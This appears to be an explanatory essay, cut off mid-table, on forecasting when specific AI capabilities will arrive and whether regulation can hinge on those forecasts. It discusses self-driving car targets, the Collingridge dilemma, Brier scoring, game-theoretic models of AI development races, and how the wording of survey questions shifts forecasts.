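# Predicting When a Specific AI Capability Will Arrive, and Whether Regulation Can Depend on the Prediction

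## What a forecast of an arrival date is

In November 2017, the UK government announced in *Building the new economy* that it wanted fully self-driving cars, with no human safety operator, on the country's roads by 2021. That date passed without them. When Uber and the British firm Wayve began selling self-driving taxi rides in London in September 2026, a licensed driver sat in every car, as Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*.

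Governments, companies and researchers give dates of this kind for many uses of artificial intelligence (AI). To check such a date, it helps to know which event it refers to. A capability is a stated task that an AI system can do at a stated level of performance. Its arrival is the first date on which some system meets a written test for it. Deployment comes later and wide use later still, and law or cost can delay either for years. The London cars carry drivers because Transport for London, the city's transport authority, licensed them as private hire vehicles, which by law must have a human in the driver's seat. The drivers' presence therefore doesn't show whether the cars could manage without them. Several cities in the US and China already have fully autonomous passenger services, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport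 in London?* (2026), and as of October 2026 Europe had none.

### Why regulators care about dates

Rules take years to make. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law in 2024, according to *Self-driving vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, and the UK government's *Driving innovation* (2025) puts the start of the full regime in the second half of 2027. That is about three years after the vote in Parliament, not counting the drafting before it. The time between deciding on a rule and its taking effect is its lead time. If the lead time is three years and the capability arrives in two, a rule decided on today comes a year late.

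Starting very early is also risky, because the drafters have to guess at the design of a product that nobody has built. They may forbid something harmless and overlook the real danger, and developers still have to pay to comply. The more common complaint about AI regulation is that it comes too late. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a "pacing problem", in which legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change, and points to generative AI, where many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely.

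David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, described this bind, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, changing it is easy, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, other things have developed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have warned it about air pollution or lead in petrol. Those harms are now well known, but cars have become very hard to change.

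*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He thought early prediction hopeless, and advised people to prefer decisions that they can correct quickly and cheaply if they turn out wrong. Croy, a philosopher, answers that correctability costs money, and that without some prediction nobody can say how much to spend on it. An official in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring it. Croy also points out that ignorance comes in degrees, since the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. This reply seems right, and it is compatible with both ways out of the dilemma that *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) lists, which are to keep regulation flexible and to predict early which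 futures are likely.

Officials can use a good arrival forecast to estimate how long they have before the technology can start to spread, and so whether a rule begun now would be ready. The forecast doesn't address Collingridge's worry about unknown effects. Someone in 1908 might have forecast to the month when a factory would build its millionth car without foreseeing smog.

### Forecasts, targets and promises

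OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines a forecast as a prediction that is as accurate as the available information allows, and a goal as something one would like to happen. A target is a goal with a date. A promise commits the speaker to doing something, so it makes sense only for things within the speaker's power.

The British date of 2021 was a target. The factsheet says the government "wants to see" the cars, and Philip Hammond, then the finance minister, called the date an objective in a television interview summarised in Road Safety GB's *Government confirms driverless cars to be tested on UK roads in 2018* (2017). The factsheet also promised to change the rules on testing, which the government could do on its own. The factsheet gave no probability for 2021, so the missed date is poor evidence of how well anyone in the government could forecast.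 It is still fair to ask why the government set a target without publishing a forecast of whether it was realistic. According to OTexts, organisations do this too often.

Company announcements are harder to classify because a launch date may be when the engineers expect to launch or a deadline meant to hurry them, and the press release can use the same wording for both. A regulator can ask the firm what probability it gives to launching by that date, and by what date it would be 90% sure of having launched.

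### The arrival distribution

An arrival distribution is a forecast that gives a probability for each possible arrival date. In an invented example, someone at the start of 2027 forecasts when a robot will first be able to clear the table and wash up after a family dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, without breaking anything, in 95 out of 100 trials.

| Arrival by the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
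| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028 | 25% |
| 2029 | 40% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| 2034 | 75% |
| 2040 | 90% |

The remaining 10% covers arrival after 2040 and the chance that the robot never arrives. The median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not, here the end of 2030. An interval is a span of dates with a stated probability of containing the arrival. The 80% interval runs from the 10% point to the 90% point, here from the end of 2027 to the end of 2040. It extends three years before the median and ten years after, which is natural because delays can last decades, while the time between a project's start and the median is limited. This lopsidedness is one reason to quote the median instead of the average. Another is that an average date doesn't exist if there is any chance that the robot never arrives.

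Forecasters who give the same median date can differ greatly on whether a rule will be in force in time. Suppose a rule on such robots has a lead time of three years and officials begin at once. It would take effect at the start of 2030, and by the table there is a 40% chance that the robot arrives first. A second forecaster might have the same 2030 median but an 80% interval running only from the end of 2029 to the end of 2031. On that forecast, the chance that the robot arrives before the rule takes effect is 10%.

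### Scoring a forecast

Weather forecasters have long had ways to score probability forecasts. The most common for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which Brier (1950) proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* while working at the US Weather Bureau. The score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

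Say a forecaster gives 80% to the robot arriving by some date. If it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. For a forecast of 10%, the score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 when the event fails to happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 when it happens. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time, so a forecaster whose average is worse than 0.25 would have done better to shrug. (Brier himself added up the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double these.)

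Because the Brier score squares the error, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. Let *q* be that probability and *p* the one she states. Her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term does not depend on what she states, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 80% therefore expects a score of 0.16 if she states 80% and 0.20 if she states 100%. Brier wanted a way of checking forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to state anything except what they believed.

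A score also needs a baseline for comparison. Brier's worked example is a set of ten rain forecasts that together score 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who wrote 30% each time would have scored a worse 0.42. For AI capabilities, the closest thing to a climate record for setting such a baseline is the history of similar past projects, which is much less complete.

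A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the events given an 80% chance come true. Brier checked this on a longer series of 85 rain forecasts. Where the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained half the time, and where it was under 20%, it rained 7% of the time. The forecasts did separate wet periods from dry ones, but the high ones were much too high. Someone who knows this record can correct for the error by reading a 90% forecast as 50%. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling wet days from dry ones. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists that maintains a guide to checking forecasts, therefore also looks for sharpness, the tendency to forecast probabilities near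 the extremes.

A simpler measure for date forecasts is the error in years, which is the actual arrival minus the median. If the robot arrives in the middle of 2033, both forecasters above are off by two and a half years. The error in years doesn't reflect that the second had given about 90% to arrival by the end of 2031, for a Brier score of 0.81 on that question, while the first had given something like 56%, for about 0.31. Errors of three years early and three years late also average to zero, so one needs the average size of the errors too. And if a capability has not arrived yet, only a minimum for its error is known, so a record restricted to capabilities that have arrived will make forecasters who were too optimistic look better than they are.

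### What one missed date can show

The table gives a 75% chance that no such robot will exist at the end of 2028, so its absence then would not show that the forecast had failed. Even an arrival in 2042 would fall within the 10% that the forecaster assigned to the robot arriving late or never.

If the forecast date passes and the capability has not arrived, this refutes a forecaster outright only if they gave arrival by that date a probability of 100%. It is still evidence about forecasters who were less certain. Suppose one gave 90% to arrival by the date and another gave 30%. The first had put a probability of 10% on the capability not arriving by then and the second 70%, so the odds that the second is the better guide should rise by a factor of seven. The final odds depend on how much one trusted each forecaster beforehand.

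Judging a forecaster's calibration takes many events. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten separate forecasts at 80% will see six or fewer come true about one time in eight, so ten results are too few to reliably distinguish her from someone whose 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time. Weather services get results every day, but few AI forecasts have resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It advises planners to use forecasts to lay out scenarios, not as single dates to optimise around. Artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, will arrive at most once, so nobody can build a track record on it. Calibration is easier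 to judge for narrow capabilities with a written test, because forecasts about them resolve far more often.

A forecast's accuracy is different from its usefulness. Weather scientists give the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right and helps no one. A model that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots can score badly and still help the person writing the public warning. An arrival forecast that is off by four years may do little harm when the capability is 25 years away, but may ruin a rule that depends on it when the capability is three years away.

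The stakes of a forecast are highest under duration-contingent regulation, whose content depends on whether regulators expect a capability soon or only after a long time. A regulator who expected arrival within three years might demand safety checks at once, while one who expected it in thirty might leave developers free to take risks. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) derive this contrast in *To regulate or not* from a mathematical model of a race to build an AI system first.

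Whether such regulation can work depends on how well people can forecast when a particular AI capability will arrive, and whether those forecasts are good enough for a regulator to base the content of a rule on them.

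## What a rule based on time to arrival must know

Han and colleagues built their race model because they had no easy access to data on how AI developers compete. It appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020. The model is small enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows that a regulator who wants to treat near and distant capabilities differently needs to know several facts besides their arrival date.

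### How the race works

Two teams compete to become the dominant supplier in some AI market, which takes *W* rounds of development at normal speed. The first team to finish wins a prize *B*, or the teams split it if they tie. Until then, the teams share revenue *b* from intermediate products each round, in proportion to their speed. In every round, a team either takes safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost *c* per round and hold the team to the normal speed of 1. A team that skips them avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed *s*, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds.

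In each round that a team skips precautions, outsiders discover this with probability *d*, and the team then earns nothing for that round. Skipping precautions can also cause a disaster that destroys everything the team has earned, including the prize. The probability of disaster is *r* if the team skips precautions in every round and *r*/2 if it skips them in half the rounds.

Teams can follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team takes precautions in the first round and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

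Strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100 teams. A team's score is its average payoff per round across its races. Occasionally a team compares its score with another team's, and the further ahead the other is, the more likely the team is to copy its strategy. Teams also sometimes switch strategies at random, so no strategy disappears for good. One strategy is favored over another if a single team using it is more likely to convert a population using the other than the reverse. In a large population, the favored strategy is the one that scores higher against an opponent who is equally likely to be using either.

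### Short races

In a short race the prize is so large compared with revenue that one can ignore *b*, *c* and *d*. Two safe teams tie and get half the prize each, which is *B*/(2*W*) per round. Two unsafe teams also tie, but they finish *s* times sooner, so they earn *s* times as much per round and keep it with probability 1 − *r*. Teams are therefore better off if everyone is safe when

1 > *s*(1 − *r*), or *r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

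Speed has value here only because the score is an average per round. If the score were measured per race, two unsafe teams would win the same prize as two safe ones but also risk disaster.

Imitation produces a different threshold. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and none of it against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. Over the two kinds of opponent, the unsafe team collects one and a half prizes to the safe team's half, which is three times as much, and it collects them *s* times faster. Safety spreads only if the risk of disaster outweighs both advantages:

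1 > 3*s*(1 − *r*), or *r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The calculation gives the same threshold for conditionally safe teams. They lose too much ground in the first round to catch up.

With *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. If the risk is below 0.33, the teams cut corners and are better off as a group for doing so. Above 0.78, the danger is great enough that safe strategies spread without a safety rule. A rule improves matters only between the two thresholds, where the teams end up unsafe although they would all have been better off safe. Below 0.33, it would make the teams worse off.

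Han and colleagues mostly use *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, and in one of their main comparisons *d* = 0.1. These values are illustrative and not estimated from any industry. In a race of 100 rounds with a risk of 0.4, two safe teams earn 51 per round each. If one of them starts to cut corners, it can expect about 91 and its rival less than 1. So the rival cuts corners as well, and both get about 46, less than if they had stayed safe.

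More competitors make this worse. With five teams in a race, the lower threshold stays at 0.33 but the upper one rises to 0.94, because a single unsafe team can beat all the others to the prize.

### Long races

When *W* is very large, the prize is too far off to matter, and only revenue affects the teams' choice. Two safe teams earn *b*/2 − *c* per round, which is 1 with the numbers above. Two unsafe teams earn (1 − *d*²)*b*/2, or 1.98, and keep it with probability 1 − *r*. The *d* is squared because the pair loses its revenue only if outsiders catch both teams in the same round. If they catch one, the other collects everything. So when *W* is very large, unsafe development is better for the teams whenever the risk *r* is below 0.495.

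The reason is that safety precautions take half of each team's income. Roughly, a team in a long race gains by skipping precautions if the share of income they take is larger than the chance of losing everything.

Conditionally safe teams do much better in a long race. An unsafe rival gains on them in the first round, but after that they act unsafely too, and the early lead matters little over thousands of rounds. With Han and colleagues' payoffs, conditional teams have an advantage over unsafe ones whenever the risk is above about 0.25. So when the risk is between 0.25 and 0.495, teams tend to end up acting safely even though they would all get higher payoffs if they all acted unsafely. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should promote speed in that range, for instance by monitoring less.

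This conclusion depends on the assumption that a conditionally safe team's payoff carries no risk of disaster against an unsafe rival, even though the team skips precautions in nearly every round. Han and colleagues also ran a version in which a disaster hurts the rival too. Conditionally safe teams then lose part of their advantage, and if the rival loses everything, there is no longer any zone in which regulators should promote speed. Teams skip precautions without encouragement wherever that raises their payoff. After this change, there is still a case for leaving distant technologies alone, but not for actively speeding them up.

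### How a wrong guess about duration reverses the advice

The prize spread over all the rounds, *B*/*W*, equals the revenue *b* when *W* is 2,500, which is roughly the boundary between short and long races. The exact turning point depends on the risk and comes from using the full payoffs in the two comparisons above. At a risk of 0.4, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones only if the race is shorter than about 2,660 rounds, and conditionally safe teams do better than unsafe ones only if it is longer than about 14,100. The table gives the same calculation for nearby risks.

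| Risk of disaster | Enforce safety | Leave the teams alone | Encourage speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | under 440 rounds | 440 to 23,700 | over 23,700 |
| 0.40 | under 2,660 | 2,660 to 14,100 | over 14,100 |
| 0.45 | under 9,200 | 9,200 to 9,800 | over 9,800 |
| 0.50 | under 6,250 | over 6,250 | never |

The argument for making regulation depend on a race's length is clearest when a regulator misjudges that length. At a risk of 0.4, a regulator who mistakes a race of 1,000 rounds for one of 20,000 would push the teams towards conduct that harms them. The opposite mistake would hold back teams that ought to go faster.

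In an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, members of the group call the two cases "AI sprints" and "AI marathons". They advise regulators to find out how long each race is likely to last and set rules accordingly, giving priority to the races due to end soonest. The article says that regulating sprints makes sense, but it leaves out the research finding that a short race needs regulation only when the risk falls in the middle zone.

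A regulator can choose a rule without being certain which kind of race is under way. Suppose the risk is 0.4, the race will last either 1,000 or 20,000 rounds, and the regulator can only make every team safe or make every team fast. The safe rule is worth 0.31 more per team per round in the shorter race and 0.16 less in the longer one, so it is the better bet if the probability of the shorter race is above about 34%. The regulator can get that kind of probability from an arrival distribution but not from a single forecast date.

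### What the regulator needs besides a date

Han and colleagues argue that the exact timing is not crucial and that a regulator needs to know only whether the race will end early or late, which would allow quite crude forecasts. They are right about the date taken alone, since at a risk of 0.4 the advice is the same whether the race lasts 100 rounds or 1,000. But a regulator must know several other things to say what counts as early.

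One of them is the length of a round, because the model measures time in rounds, not years. At one round a month, 2,500 rounds take 208 years, and at one a week they take 48. On the paper's numbers, a capability forecast to arrive in 2040 would therefore belong to a short race, and so would one forecast for 2070 unless rounds were very quick.

The dividing line depends on the size of the prize relative to the revenue earned along the way. If the prize were 100 times the revenue per round instead of 2,500 times, the line would fall at 100 rounds, or a little over eight years at one round a month. Two capabilities with the same forecast date could therefore fall on opposite sides of the line if one would give its winner a monopoly and the other a modest lead. People who forecast arrival dates don't usually estimate this ratio, so a regulator would have to get it from somewhere else.

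In the model, the race ends when a team gains the dominant position and collects the prize, which also isn't quite the same as the capability arriving. For many products, a regulator therefore needs a forecast of deployment or wide use.

The risk of disaster matters even more. In the table, a rise in the risk from 0.35 to 0.45 increases the race length below which safety needs enforcing from 440 rounds to 9,200. The advice for a race of 5,000 rounds therefore changes from "leave alone" to "enforce safety". Nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster from a technology that doesn't exist yet to within five percentage points, so even an excellent forecast of duration would often leave the advice undecided. The speed gained by cutting corners is just as hard to observe in advance, and in short races it determines both thresholds.

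Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, a summary of the group's work, concedes much of this. He writes that even if regulators can assess how long a race will last, they still have to estimate the risk and the gain from cutting corners, and the data for that usually don't exist at an early stage. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it applies to the risk at least as strongly as to the date. Han also roughly sorts real cases. He expected general AI to take a very long time and self-driving cars to become safer than average human drivers soon, but he gives no dates or probabilities for these forecasts.

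The advice also depends on the cost of safety. If precautions cost 0.5 per round instead of 1, two safe teams in a very long race would earn 1.5 each, against 1.19 for two unsafe teams at a risk of 0.4. Safety would then be better for the teams at every length of race, so the advice would never reverse. At this risk, it reverses only if precautions take up more than about 40% of a team's income. That may be true for some products, but Han and colleagues chose a cost of 1 for illustration.

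A more serious gap is that welfare is measured as the teams' average payoff. A disaster lowers the payoff of the team that caused it, and in the extended version its rival's, but harm to anyone outside the race isn't counted. A regulator of medical software or self-driving cars worries mostly about patients and pedestrians. In a very long race at a risk of 0.4, all-unsafe development beats all-safe development by only 0.19 per round. That advantage disappears if each disaster also does harm to outsiders worth a quarter of what the responsible team loses. A real disaster could easily harm the public more than that, which would make safety better in long races as well as short ones. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt the "encourage speed" half of the advice.

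Han and colleagues point out that their model fixes *W*, which might change in reality. The discovery of safety failures or a loss of public trust in AI could lengthen a race. The teams' conduct also affects the arrival date directly. With *s* = 1.5, a race that takes ten years when every team acts safely takes six years and eight months when none does. A forecast of the arrival date therefore includes a guess about how carefully developers will behave, which is what the rule is supposed to change.

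Talk about timing can itself change how developers behave. In the journal version, Han and colleagues invoke the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that a belief can become real through its consequences. If developers believe they are in a race, they will start to cut corners whether or not the capability is close. An official announcement that it is close could strengthen that belief.

### Rules that need less foresight

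The same group then asked whether a regulator could do without some of this knowledge. They first tried sanctions on all unsafe conduct, whatever the risk. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) adds safe teams that punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, which also reduces their own speed somewhat. In practice, the punishment might be reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate.

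In short races of middling risk, punishment reduces unsafe development, and it can do so even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. When the risk is low, and punishment slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses fast development that would have left the teams better off. Blanket sanctions therefore over-regulate some short races, and a rule that treats "arriving soon" as sufficient grounds for strictness could do the same.

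Rewards avoid this problem. Safe teams help other safe teams go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. In low-risk races the rewards change nothing, since unsafe teams still win. In the middle zone they are generally weaker than punishment, unless the help slows the giver considerably but is very effective. In one of the study's examples, a team gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a safe partner's. By the study's formula, that lowers the risk at which the rewarding strategy gains an advantage over the unsafe one from 0.78 to 0.44. These results support preferring rewards while the risk is unknown and reserving strong sanctions for technologies already known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products.

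Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) get further with a different design in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before a race begins, the two teams may sign a binding agreement to be safe. If both sign, a team that breaks the agreement faces a sanction from its rival or an outside institution. A team that refuses to sign may cut corners freely. Teams that sign take precautions only when the other side has signed too, so a team that refuses no longer gets an easy win against a careful rival.

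Suppose the race lasts 100 rounds. Two teams that sign an agreement and keep it each earn about 51 per round, minus a small amount for making the agreement. If either refuses to sign, both cut corners. At a risk of 0.2, each then earns about 62 per round, so they are better off refusing. At a risk of 0.6, each earns about 31, so they are better off signing. The simulations follow this pattern. Teams that refuse to sign dominate at low risk, teams that sign and punish breaches dominate in the lower part of the middle zone, and at higher risks most teams are safe without any agreement. The regulator doesn't have to know the risk in advance, because the teams choose for themselves whether to sign.

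However, the model relies on imitation to reveal the risk. Teams copy whoever did well, so the population learns from the disasters of its unsafe members. Companies that compete for one product after another might learn this way, but for a capability that arrives only once, there is no earlier race to learn from. The agreements also need real penalties, since teams that sign and then cheat can survive when punishment is inefficient. The study covers commitments only in short races. A regulator who cares about harm to bystanders could hardly give every company the right to opt out.

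Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated more after making commitments, but everyone in those experiments could tell which behaviour was good for the group. In an AI race, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, which behaviour is good depends on a risk that may become clear only once a product is in wide use.

The original model assumes that every team is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the teams on networks. Regular grids, in which every team has the same number of rivals, made almost no difference. On networks where a few teams have very many connections and most have few, unsafe development became rarer at almost every level of risk, in both short and long races. Real industries look more like these uneven networks, so the original model may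 overstate how often regulators need to step in. The study also suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry by intervening with a small minority of its members.

These follow-ups are mathematical models and simulations, like the original, and share some of its simplifications. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, notes that the group concentrated on teams that are either safe or unsafe throughout, and that the combined effect of networks with sanctions or commitments is still to be worked out. A real developer can take some precautions and skip others, or start carefully and hurry towards the end. If developers hurried towards the end, the pressure to cut corners would grow as the predicted date approached, which would matter a lot to a regulator relying on a forecast.

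## Defining the capability so that its arrival can be checked

People use "self-driving" both for a car that steers itself down a motorway while the driver watches and for a taxi with nobody at the wheel. "AI that codes" can mean a program that completes a line of code or one that builds a website from a paragraph of instructions. Nobody can date the arrival of either capability until someone writes down what would count. Forecasters call these written conditions resolution criteria.

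Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, call a question a "proto-question" if its general meaning is clear but its wording is too loose to settle the answer. "When will AI be able to code?" is a proto-question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to a much more precise version, which asks when an AI model will succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, already publishes that kind of measurement. The best model's result in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, so the forecasters also knew how far models were from the eight-hour threshold.

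### Four dates for one capability

Even a well-described capability can have four arrival dates. The benchmark date is when a system first reaches a set score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. The demonstration date is when a system first does the real job. The sale date is when a company first sells the product legally, and the date of wide use is when a large share of the people who could use it do. A benchmark or a demonstration can serve as the written test for arrival.

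Waymo, the self-driving company that began as a Google project, illustrates the last three. In October 2015 a blind man named Steve Mahan rode through Austin, Texas, in a prototype with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Waymo (2020) calls this the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. The company launched its taxi app in late 2018 with a safety driver in every car, as New Atlas reported, and opened the driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. A forecast of a self-driving taxi service by the end of 2018 would therefore be correct if cars with safety drivers count, and nearly two years too early if they don't.

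When Waymo comes into wide use is still open to argument. By September 2026 the service had reached 14 US cities, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or roughly one for every 25 Californians, according to state regulator data cited in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Whether that counts as wide use depends on the threshold, so a forecast of wide use also needs to specify a number.

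Forecasters can also be nearly exact about benchmarks and far off about use. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people around the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that helped score them, found that the median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%. The actual top score was 40.7%. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, a rough measure of use, was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

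Some of that error came from the question. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline therefore explains only a small part of the error, and the rest came from revenue growing faster than they expected, by about 4.8 times.

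### How wording moves a forecast

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

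An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to take over every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the one for occupations moved 48 years earlier, both less than the 69-year difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.

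Grace and colleagues don't know why. The task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question did not. The occupation question also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first of a job that is hard to automate may have made people more cautious.

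Articles citing the survey usually omit the later date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 of them. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. He recommends treating the two questions as versions of the same one and pooling the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That is a fairer summary than 2047 alone, but a regulator still cannot tell from it which question the respondents thought they were answering.

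The survey also asked about 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry. It defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year if it chose to. This definition gives a fifth date, earlier than the demonstration. No public event marks that date, and if a lab could build the system but chooses not to, a judge has nothing to examine.

Forecasts also depend on whether the question fixes the year and asks for a probability ("how likely is it by 2043?") or fixes the probability and asks for a year ("by when is it 50% likely?"). Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The raw answers differ in the same way. Asked for the year with a 50% chance, the median respondent said 20 years.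 Asked for probabilities, the median respondent gave 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. Someone with a settled probability distribution over arrival dates would give consistent answers to both questions.

This happened for individual jobs too. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the chance that machines could fully replace shop assistants by 2043, and the median answer was 50%. They asked the other half for the year by which that chance would reach 50%, and about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

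This should concern regulators because they would naturally ask about a fixed year. An official who needs three years to bring a rule into force wants to know the chance that the capability arrives before then, and questions of that form produced later forecasts in all three surveys. Nobody has shown which form is more accurate. Asking both ways takes little extra effort and at least shows how much the forecast depends on the form of the question.

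### How questions fail at resolution

Some forecasting questions turn out to have no answer when they are due to be checked. Metaculus, a forecasting website whose staff edit questions carefully, has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. They also checked 100 questions written by their own AI system and found three that needed annulling because data were missing. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. In the other two, the source named in the question did not publish the required figure. These questions ran for about three months, while a question about an AI capability may have to remain answerable for ten years.

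One question in the survey by Binksmith and colleagues became unanswerable in less than a year. OpenAI used to rate its models for four kinds of risk, including persuasion, on a scale from Low to Critical. Persuasion stood at Medium, and Binksmith and colleagues asked respondents whether OpenAI would report a rating of High or above by the end of 2025. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list, and the company was left to handle that risk by other means, such as restrictions on political campaigning with its tools. After that, no model could receive a persuasion rating, however persuasive it was, so the question closed without an answer.

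Two of the other three questions asked whether a model would reach Medium, one for cybersecurity and one for autonomy. Both resolved Yes because OpenAI models had reached that level before April. The new framework has only two levels, High and Critical, so if a model had first reached Medium in May, those questions would have been left open as well. The last question concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark it ambiguous, but it counted as a Yes in the final scoring.

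OpenAI was free to revise its own scorecard. The question was weak because it depended on a category that one company could delete. A regulator who tied a rule to such a category would give the regulated firm the same power.

The survey's benchmark questions were more careful. For Cybench, a set of 40 security tasks, Binksmith and colleagues fixed the version published in August 2024. For a set of programming problems, they didn't count a reported 71.7% from OpenAI's o3 model because it was the best of five attempts, and working programmers usually can't check their answers against hidden tests. Even so, the top Cybench score of 82% came from a run of 39 of the 40 tasks, as the forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) noted. If the question had been whether any model would pass 81%, the answer would have depended on the missing task.

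In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence gave AI about a 20% chance of being able, by the end of the year, to write from scratch a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, proof-checking software had confirmed the results, and the blog's author announced that AI had beaten the forecast. Several people replied that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. Planned Obsolescence's August scoring called the item ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because its author had been thinking mainly of the mathematics.

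The word "could" added to the difficulty. The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* bar AI agents from being named as authors, so judging whether an AI system "could" publish there in its own name means guessing what editors would do with a submission that their rules forbid.

Another forecast from the same list, that AI would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, was easy to check because the contest supplied the problems, the marking and the date. In July several systems got full marks. By contrast, when the author asked two AI models whether AI could yet organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, one answered that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other disagreed.

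A test that is easy to score can mislead. The same author remarks that easily specified tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI, so AI tends to pass such a test before it can do the messier job the test stands for. Epoch AI makes a similar point about a benchmark of machine learning research, where the tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. It still seems better to forecast when AI will pass the clean test, and to estimate separately how far the test is from the job, than to forecast something that nobody can score.

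### A worked rewrite

Suppose that, after the UK missed its 2021 target for self-driving cars, officials want a proper forecast for London and start with "Will fully self-driving cars be on London's roads by 2030?" An optimist could answer yes after one test car had driven for one night, while a sceptic could answer no until dealers sold such cars to anyone. The version below removes this ambiguity by specifying seven things, using invented figures.

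| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | The cars of any one company, running the software it uses every day |
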